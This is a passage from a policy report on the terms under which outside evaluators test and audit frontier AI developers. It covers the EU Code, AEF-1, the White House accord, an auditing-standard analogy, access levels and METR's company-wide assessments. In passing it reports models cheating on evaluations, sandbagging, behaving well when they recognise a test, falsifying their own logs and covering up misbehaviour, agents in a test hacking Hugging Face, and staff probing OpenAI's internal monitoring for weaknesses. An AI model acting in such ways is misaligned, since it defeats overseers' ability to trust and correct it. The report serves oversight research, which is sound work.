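Appendix 3.5 sets no such limit for evaluators who test a model before release. The developer must give the AI Office any available reports from these evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. OpenAI's right to approve what evaluators publish about unreleased models therefore doesn't clearly conflict with the Code. As a result, evaluators have the weakest publication rights before release, when their findings could still affect the decision to release the model.

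### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also written minimum terms for themselves. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the nonprofit founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators. On December 4, 2025, the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist whose full title includes "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations".

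AEF-1 has no legal force, but some evaluators use it. In every model assessment, SecureBio follows principles that expand on the standard. METR was also an early user, in a pilot with four AI companies.

In September 2026, the forum proposed terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 200 people have signed, presents AEF-1 as one example of the kind of terms it wants. Its main conditions are:

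- Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, except where customers' data needs protection.
- Evaluators keep full editorial control and can speak directly to the company's board.
- The company can ask for redactions only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
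- Evaluators have protection against lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unflattering.
- The company uses several evaluation organisations and lets them report where they disagree.

The letter sets no minimum number of days. This matters more for a team that gets a model two weeks before launch than for evaluators who stay inside a company for months. The wording on redactions is ambiguous. It probably means that the company has a fixed time to request cuts, but it could also mean that the cuts must expire. Under the first reading, a company could keep important evidence secret forever if it requested the cuts in time.

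Several signatories work for evaluators that would benefit from these terms, including METR, SecureBio and AVERI. That is a reason to check whether each term is necessary, but evaluators also know best which limits have weakened their work.

The sharpest criticism of AEF-1 concerns independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers at the company being evaluated. He also objects that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. A future version could close all these gaps by asking for more disclosure or banning certain ties.

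Bak-Coleman's other main objection is that an evaluator who wants to test the next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. This is harder to address because evaluators can't remove that pressure by writing their own standards. A law could reduce the pressure by requiring outside evaluation and limiting a developer's power to replace an evaluator that criticises it.

### Illinois and the White House accord

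Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual outside audits and redacted public reports from 2028. A developer therefore can't keep an unfavourable audit entirely secret, although the redactions could still hide important evidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys other state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals.

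An annual audit is a poor way to check each new model, because a developer could release several between audits. It is better suited to checking how a company operates, such as whether its monitoring catches misbehaviour, because the auditor doesn't have to finish before a particular launch.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 has an earlier deadline but much less force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord originally had no dates, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones that the companies agreed to in December:

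| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

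None of these commitments covers what the auditor may see, how long the audit should last or who may read the results. The minimum standards due in January apply to the companies' own controls, not to the audits. As Stan points out, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. A company could satisfy its first deadline by signing a contract on December 31, and its board committee could meet a month later, before the auditor had found anything.

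Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements for assessors, but the criticism is sound. Under the December commitments, a firm could help design a company's safeguards, audit a narrow selection of them and issue a favourable report.

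### What evaluators should disclose

If a developer limits an evaluation, readers need to know how. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook offers voluntary guidance on what evaluations should disclose. Its examples of GPT-5.5's scaffold and GPT-5.4's cheating show why reports should state which scaffold produced a score and how the evaluator counted runs in which the model cheated.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state the purpose of an evaluation and the kind of use it represents, such as use by an ordinary user, a specialist or someone with malicious aims. For instance, a test with the production safeguards switched on may show what an ordinary customer can do, but it provides little evidence of what someone who has stolen the weights could do.

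Disclosure helps readers interpret a result, but it doesn't establish when the evidence is too weak for an evaluator to draw any conclusion. Financial auditors have rules for making that judgment.

### How financial auditors respond to restricted access

International Standard on Auditing 705, or ISA 705, covers auditors who can't get enough evidence about a company's accounts. Many countries use the international standards, and the United States has similar rules. If a client's managers restrict the audit after it has begun, the auditor takes these steps:

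1. Ask the managers to remove the restriction.
2. If they refuse, tell the people who oversee them, usually the board, and look for another way to get the evidence.
3. If there is no other way, and the missing evidence could hide a significant but contained error, give a **qualified opinion**. This means that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of the gap.
4. If the missing evidence could affect the accounts much more widely, withdraw where that is practical and legal. Otherwise, give a **disclaimer**, which means expressing no opinion.

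A related standard, ISA 210, generally tells auditors to turn down the work if the client's proposed terms would already lead to a disclaimer.

ISA 705 also covers missing evidence that nobody withheld on purpose. For example, a company might appoint its auditor too late to observe the annual stock count. The auditor still has to find other evidence or modify the opinion. If managers caused the gap, the auditor also has to consider whether they might be hiding something. Similarly, an AI evaluator should limit its conclusions when a checkpoint arrives late, even if the delay was an honest mistake.

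To apply these rules, an AI evaluator would first need to decide whether a gap is significant, for example by asking whether filling it could plausibly push the model's score past a danger threshold. Suppose a model scores 28% on a test of hazardous biology and the threshold is 50%. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the best prompt attack raised the average score of models that had undergone unlearning by 4 percentage points, while the best attack on activations or weights raised it by 33. If those figures applied here, the evaluator could tolerate a missing round of prompt testing but not a missing fine-tuning test.

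METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max resembles an auditor's qualified opinion, because METR reached a conclusion but disclosed the gaps in its evidence. Apollo Research gave the equivalent of a disclaimer of opinion on Claude Opus 4.6.

Withdrawal is harder to copy from auditing to AI evaluation. If an auditor resigns from a company listed in the US, the company has to announce it within four business days. An AI evaluator that withdraws may be unable to mention that the evaluation took place, because the contract can make even its own terms confidential. Withdrawal would warn the public only if evaluators had a right to announce it, or if a public list already showed that the evaluation had begun.

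A modified opinion also has more serious consequences for a listed company than for an AI developer. A disclaimer generally doesn't satisfy US filing rules, so the company has a strong reason to hand over the missing evidence. Anthropic, by contrast, released Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo. Under the EU Code, a developer has to explain how outside evaluators' input affected its decision, but a disclaimer from one of them doesn't block the release.

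One auditing rule would need to change for AI evaluations. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because readers might give that part too much weight. AI evaluators often study separate questions, and it would be wasteful to discard a sound finding about hacking because the alignment tests failed. They could instead give a separate opinion on each question, with any disclaimer as prominent as the favourable findings.

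### The terms side by side

| Text | Force and date | Main terms for evaluators | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Optional way to comply with a binding law; published July 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | "Appropriate" access and information; 20 business days or more as an example; a 30-business-day limit on delaying findings about released models | No stated basis or start date for the 20 days; no similar publication limit before release |
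| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard; December 2025 | Minimum operating conditions, including checks for conflicts of interest | Evaluators still depend on developers for future access |
| AI Evaluator Forum's open letter | No legal force; September 2026 | Access equal to senior staff; full editorial control; time-limited redaction process | No minimum number of days |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding law; signed July 2026, audits from 2028 | Annual outside audit; redacted report public within 30 days | Yearly audits can't keep up with model releases |
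| White House accord | Voluntary; signed September 2026 | Companies hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 | December commitments include no terms on access, length or publication |
| OpenAI's playbook | Voluntary guidance; May 2026 | Disclosure of how evaluators tested the model | Nobody has to follow it |
| ISA 705 | Professional standard for financial audits | Qualified opinion, disclaimer or withdrawal when evidence is missing | Doesn't apply to AI evaluations |

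## Proposals for graded access and continuous assessment

The EU Code asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not specify what that means for a particular model. Two proposals from January 2026 try to settle this by defining levels of access, with more access for evaluators who need to support stronger claims. Some evaluators argue that outsiders should assess the whole company at regular intervals, because a short test before each release misses too much even when access is good.

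### Three Access Levels for testing a model

Charnock and colleagues define three Access Levels (AL1 to AL3) for tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: checkpoints, helpful-only version, chain of thought, safety filters on or off | System prompt, main topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
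| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, output probabilities, sampling settings | How the developer ran its own tests, how it configures the model's tools | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, custom fine-tuning methods, direct access to safety filters | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Significant jumps where the release decision depends on the evaluation |

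Charnock and colleagues based the levels on published evaluation reports, existing standards, research on open-weight models and discussions with experts. They then matched the levels to three phrases in the Code's definition of "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They didn't measure error rates, so the scheme can't show how many dangerous capabilities an evaluator would miss at AL1 but find at AL2.

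Another drawback of basing the levels on current practice is that if most developers gave evaluators too little, "best practice" would also be too little. Time is the exception, because the 20 business days come from the Code. Several developers have offered most of the model access in AL1, but none is known to have met AL1's time requirement since late 2024.

The scheme is also inconsistent about time. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluators at AL1 as having too little time to design new tests or repeat old ones, and say AL2 comes with longer windows. But they give both levels the same minimum of 20 business days. They also assume that the size of the evaluation team stays constant, so a developer could meet the time requirement even if the evaluator had only one person available.

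The experiments described earlier give stronger support for moving from AL1 to AL2 than from AL2 to AL3. Fine-tuning, which AL2 adds, recovered hazardous knowledge that prompts had missed and exposed a sandbagging model. Tools that only read activations, which belong mostly to AL3, have a much weaker record. The best argument for AL3 is that evaluators need to change activations to test whether a model behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested.

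Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now. OpenAI has already offered fine-tuning on custom data and access to output probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given government evaluators several versions of their safety classifiers and details of how their safeguards work. A developer that can already provide these kinds of access separately would struggle to argue that it can't combine them, although setting up a secure interface for an unreleased model would still take staff time.

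Choosing the level is harder because the scheme recommends AL1 for a minor update and AL2 for a large jump, and the size of the jump is one of the things the evaluation is supposed to measure. The Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models has the same weakness.

The claim a developer wants to make is a better guide to the access an evaluator needs than the size of the update. If the developer claims that training has removed a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, the evaluator needs to be able to fine-tune the model, even if the update is small. Charnock and colleagues allow for this, since they say a developer can give different levels of access, information and time in the same evaluation.

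### Four assurance levels for auditing a company

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) to rate the strength of an audit's conclusions. The levels range from time-limited audits to continuous verification. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's claims and examine the whole company.

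AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seems to fit this level because METR tested one model and accepted several of OpenAI's statements without checking them.

Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and be able to judge risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and early pilots.

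An evaluator could therefore have deep access to a model and still reach only a low level of assurance. White-box access to a finished model wouldn't show whether thieves could steal its weights, or whether the company's monitoring would catch the model misbehaving in use. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to examine one part of a company and treat the result as an assessment of the whole company.

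One proposal is that audit findings should expire. Each report would state its assumptions, and its conclusions would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true. At regular intervals, auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. A new release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously check through the API for changes in the model's behavior.

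Cotra argues that developers' safety claims are too vague to verify, which is a problem for any scheme of this kind. She adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI, and that the field lacks settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control. AAL-2 should therefore work better for checking matters such as who can access a model's weights than for checking whether the model is aligned.

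### Why some evaluators want to look beyond releases

In January 2025, METR argued that pre-release testing is an inadequate way to manage the risks of AI models because the models can be dangerous before public deployment. The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face supports this argument, since the agents responsible were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests and the damage didn't depend on a product launch.

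METR says its GPT-5 evaluation, which considered whether that model or its near successors could cause a catastrophic loss of control, inspired it to extend risk assessment across the industry. After its first pilot with four companies, METR called periodic company assessments "much more promising" for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its release. It said the pilot's breadth had let it limit its estimate of the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed.

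METR's current proposal covers three subjects:

- **Alignment:** what a developer's internal incidents reveal, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour.
- **Control:** whether agents inside the company could get away with serious harm.
- **AI research:** how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

An evaluator with two weeks of API access would struggle with all three. Incidents are recorded in the developer's logs, monitoring runs on its internal systems, and a speed-up becomes visible only over many months. Some of these, such as monitoring, also outlast any single model. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. If the same system monitors the next model, OpenAI can still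 use those findings.

Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess training runs as well. In work it published in July 2026, an intermediate checkpoint and a late one behaved differently in one test scenario, with measured rates of 40% and 87%. An evaluator who saw only one could be wrong about the other by a factor of two. Repeating the test on the same checkpoint would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal the difference.

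Testing several checkpoints also leaves fewer runs for each. In the earlier example, an evaluator with 20 business days could complete 840 long runs. Divided among five checkpoints, that is 168 runs each. With 168 runs, the evaluator has an 85% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 runs of a given checkpoint. Assessments of training runs are therefore better at tracking changes in common behaviours than at finding rare ones.

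### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's second exercise covered a single company and focused on AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and occupied the equivalent of two and a half METR employees. METR held about 15 interviews and used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

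That period contains 57 weekdays, nearly three times the Code's 20-day example. It amounts to roughly 140 days of work by one person.

Anthropic gave METR internal data on several stages of training, the computing power it used in each area, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to METR's description, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also received forecasts of a future model's results and Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work.

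METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
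|---|---|
| METR's main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Adding internal data on unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This change is modest compared with METR's uncertainty, but a single jump and a continuing acceleration imply very different things about the next year, and a pre-release test of one model couldn't have shown which was happening.

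METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, though it was very unsure. Even with longer access, METR still had to use judgement, because it is hard to tell from the same data how fast Anthropic would have progressed without its AI tools.

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers learn more from the table than from a general statement that material was redacted, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

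Anthropic has since described a longer-term arrangement. In October, it said it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, says that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues, whose October review was subject to a veto, expected future work to have different terms.

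METR's two exercises aren't yet periodic assessment. The first studied rogue deployments at four companies and the second studied research speed at one, so readers can't compare them to see whether a company has become safer. To make that comparison possible, METR or another evaluator would have to return to the same company with the same questions.

### Cost, staff and security

Continuous assessment would need more people than the field can easily supply. Suppose assessing each of METR's three subjects at one company took two and a half people eleven weeks. Assessing all three at once at the four companies in METR's first pilot would require 30 people. If each person did two assessments in six months, 15 people could complete a round every half-year, with about four weeks to spare.

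Fifteen people is realistic for a well-funded field. METR alone raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, though that also has to cover its other work. Finding suitable people is probably harder than paying them, since the same experts are in demand for pre-release tests and incident investigations. Getting a second opinion from another organisation would double the number of people needed.

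Brundage and colleagues want the supply of auditors to grow quickly without lowering quality. They propose an accreditation scheme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. They also want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. These would protect independence but worsen the shortage of auditors at first, because many of the people who understand these systems have recently worked for a developer.

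Fifteen interviews in eleven weeks is a small burden for the developer. Preparing and protecting the data probably took more work. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies may lack staff experienced in setting up secure access, and suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation.

Longer access also gives attackers another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but an evaluator holding several companies' training secrets would attract more capable attackers.

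Charnock and colleagues also warn that someone who evaluates several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They suggest accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, and on-site rooms for reading the most sensitive documents. METR's work inside Anthropic shows that a developer can accept these risks, but general know-how is harder to protect than documents.

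### Evidence that outsiders can't check

A long assessment can depend on the developer's records even more than a short test does. METR measured Anthropic's progress with Anthropic's own version of a benchmark index. When METR included other developers' models, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. An evaluator needs independent measurements to resolve that kind of doubt.

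Even an honest developer may have unreliable records. Agents at OpenAI falsified entries in their own logs, and in October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It recommended that companies protect the tools that log their agents' actions as carefully as other security-critical systems. Secure enclaves can help confirm which software ran, but not whether an older log is complete. AAL-4 is meant to deal with deception by the company. Until it is feasible, auditors will have to compare separate records of the same events, as METR did with OpenAI's transcripts.

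Secrecy limits what everyone else can learn. Mowshowitz notes that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The analysis would be valuable to a rival, but it is also what a government would most need to judge how urgent the problem is. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions in exchange for the investigation and suggests that Congress use its power to demand the full report.

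Brundage and colleagues propose giving the unredacted version of an audit to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. This would help the people who make decisions, but not outside scientists. Cotra thinks those scientists need the evidence partly to judge the evaluators. If a report contains only a verdict, readers can't tell whether the evaluator did a thorough job or was too friendly to the company.

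### When an assessment could stop a release

One advantage of testing before release is that the results arrive when the developer has to make a decision. A periodic assessment can finish too late to affect that decision. METR's November review of Anthropic's automated research covered models as of July 15, and METR published it 113 days later. By then, METR had published its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

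Faster progress makes this delay a bigger problem. If capabilities grow at twice the old rate, a yearly audit covers what used to be two years of progress. Auditors would have to return every six months to keep the amount of progress between audits the same. At METR's lower figure of 1.3 times, they would have to return about every nine months, and at 3 times, every four months.

A developer could restore the stopping point by agreeing to limits in advance. For example, an assessment might conclude that the developer's monitoring is adequate for agents up to a certain level of ability. If a new model exceeded that level in early tests, the developer would have to wait for another review before giving it internal access or releasing it. This would turn the expiry conditions that Brundage and colleagues propose into a rule that could delay a model. The rule would work only if outsiders could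 check the early test results and if the developer had committed to it before knowing the consequences of a delay.

Some problems will still appear only in the final model. For example, a company-wide review a few months earlier would have missed the weak refusals that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra. But evaluators who already know the company's systems and earlier results could spend more of a short pre-release window on what has changed in the new model.
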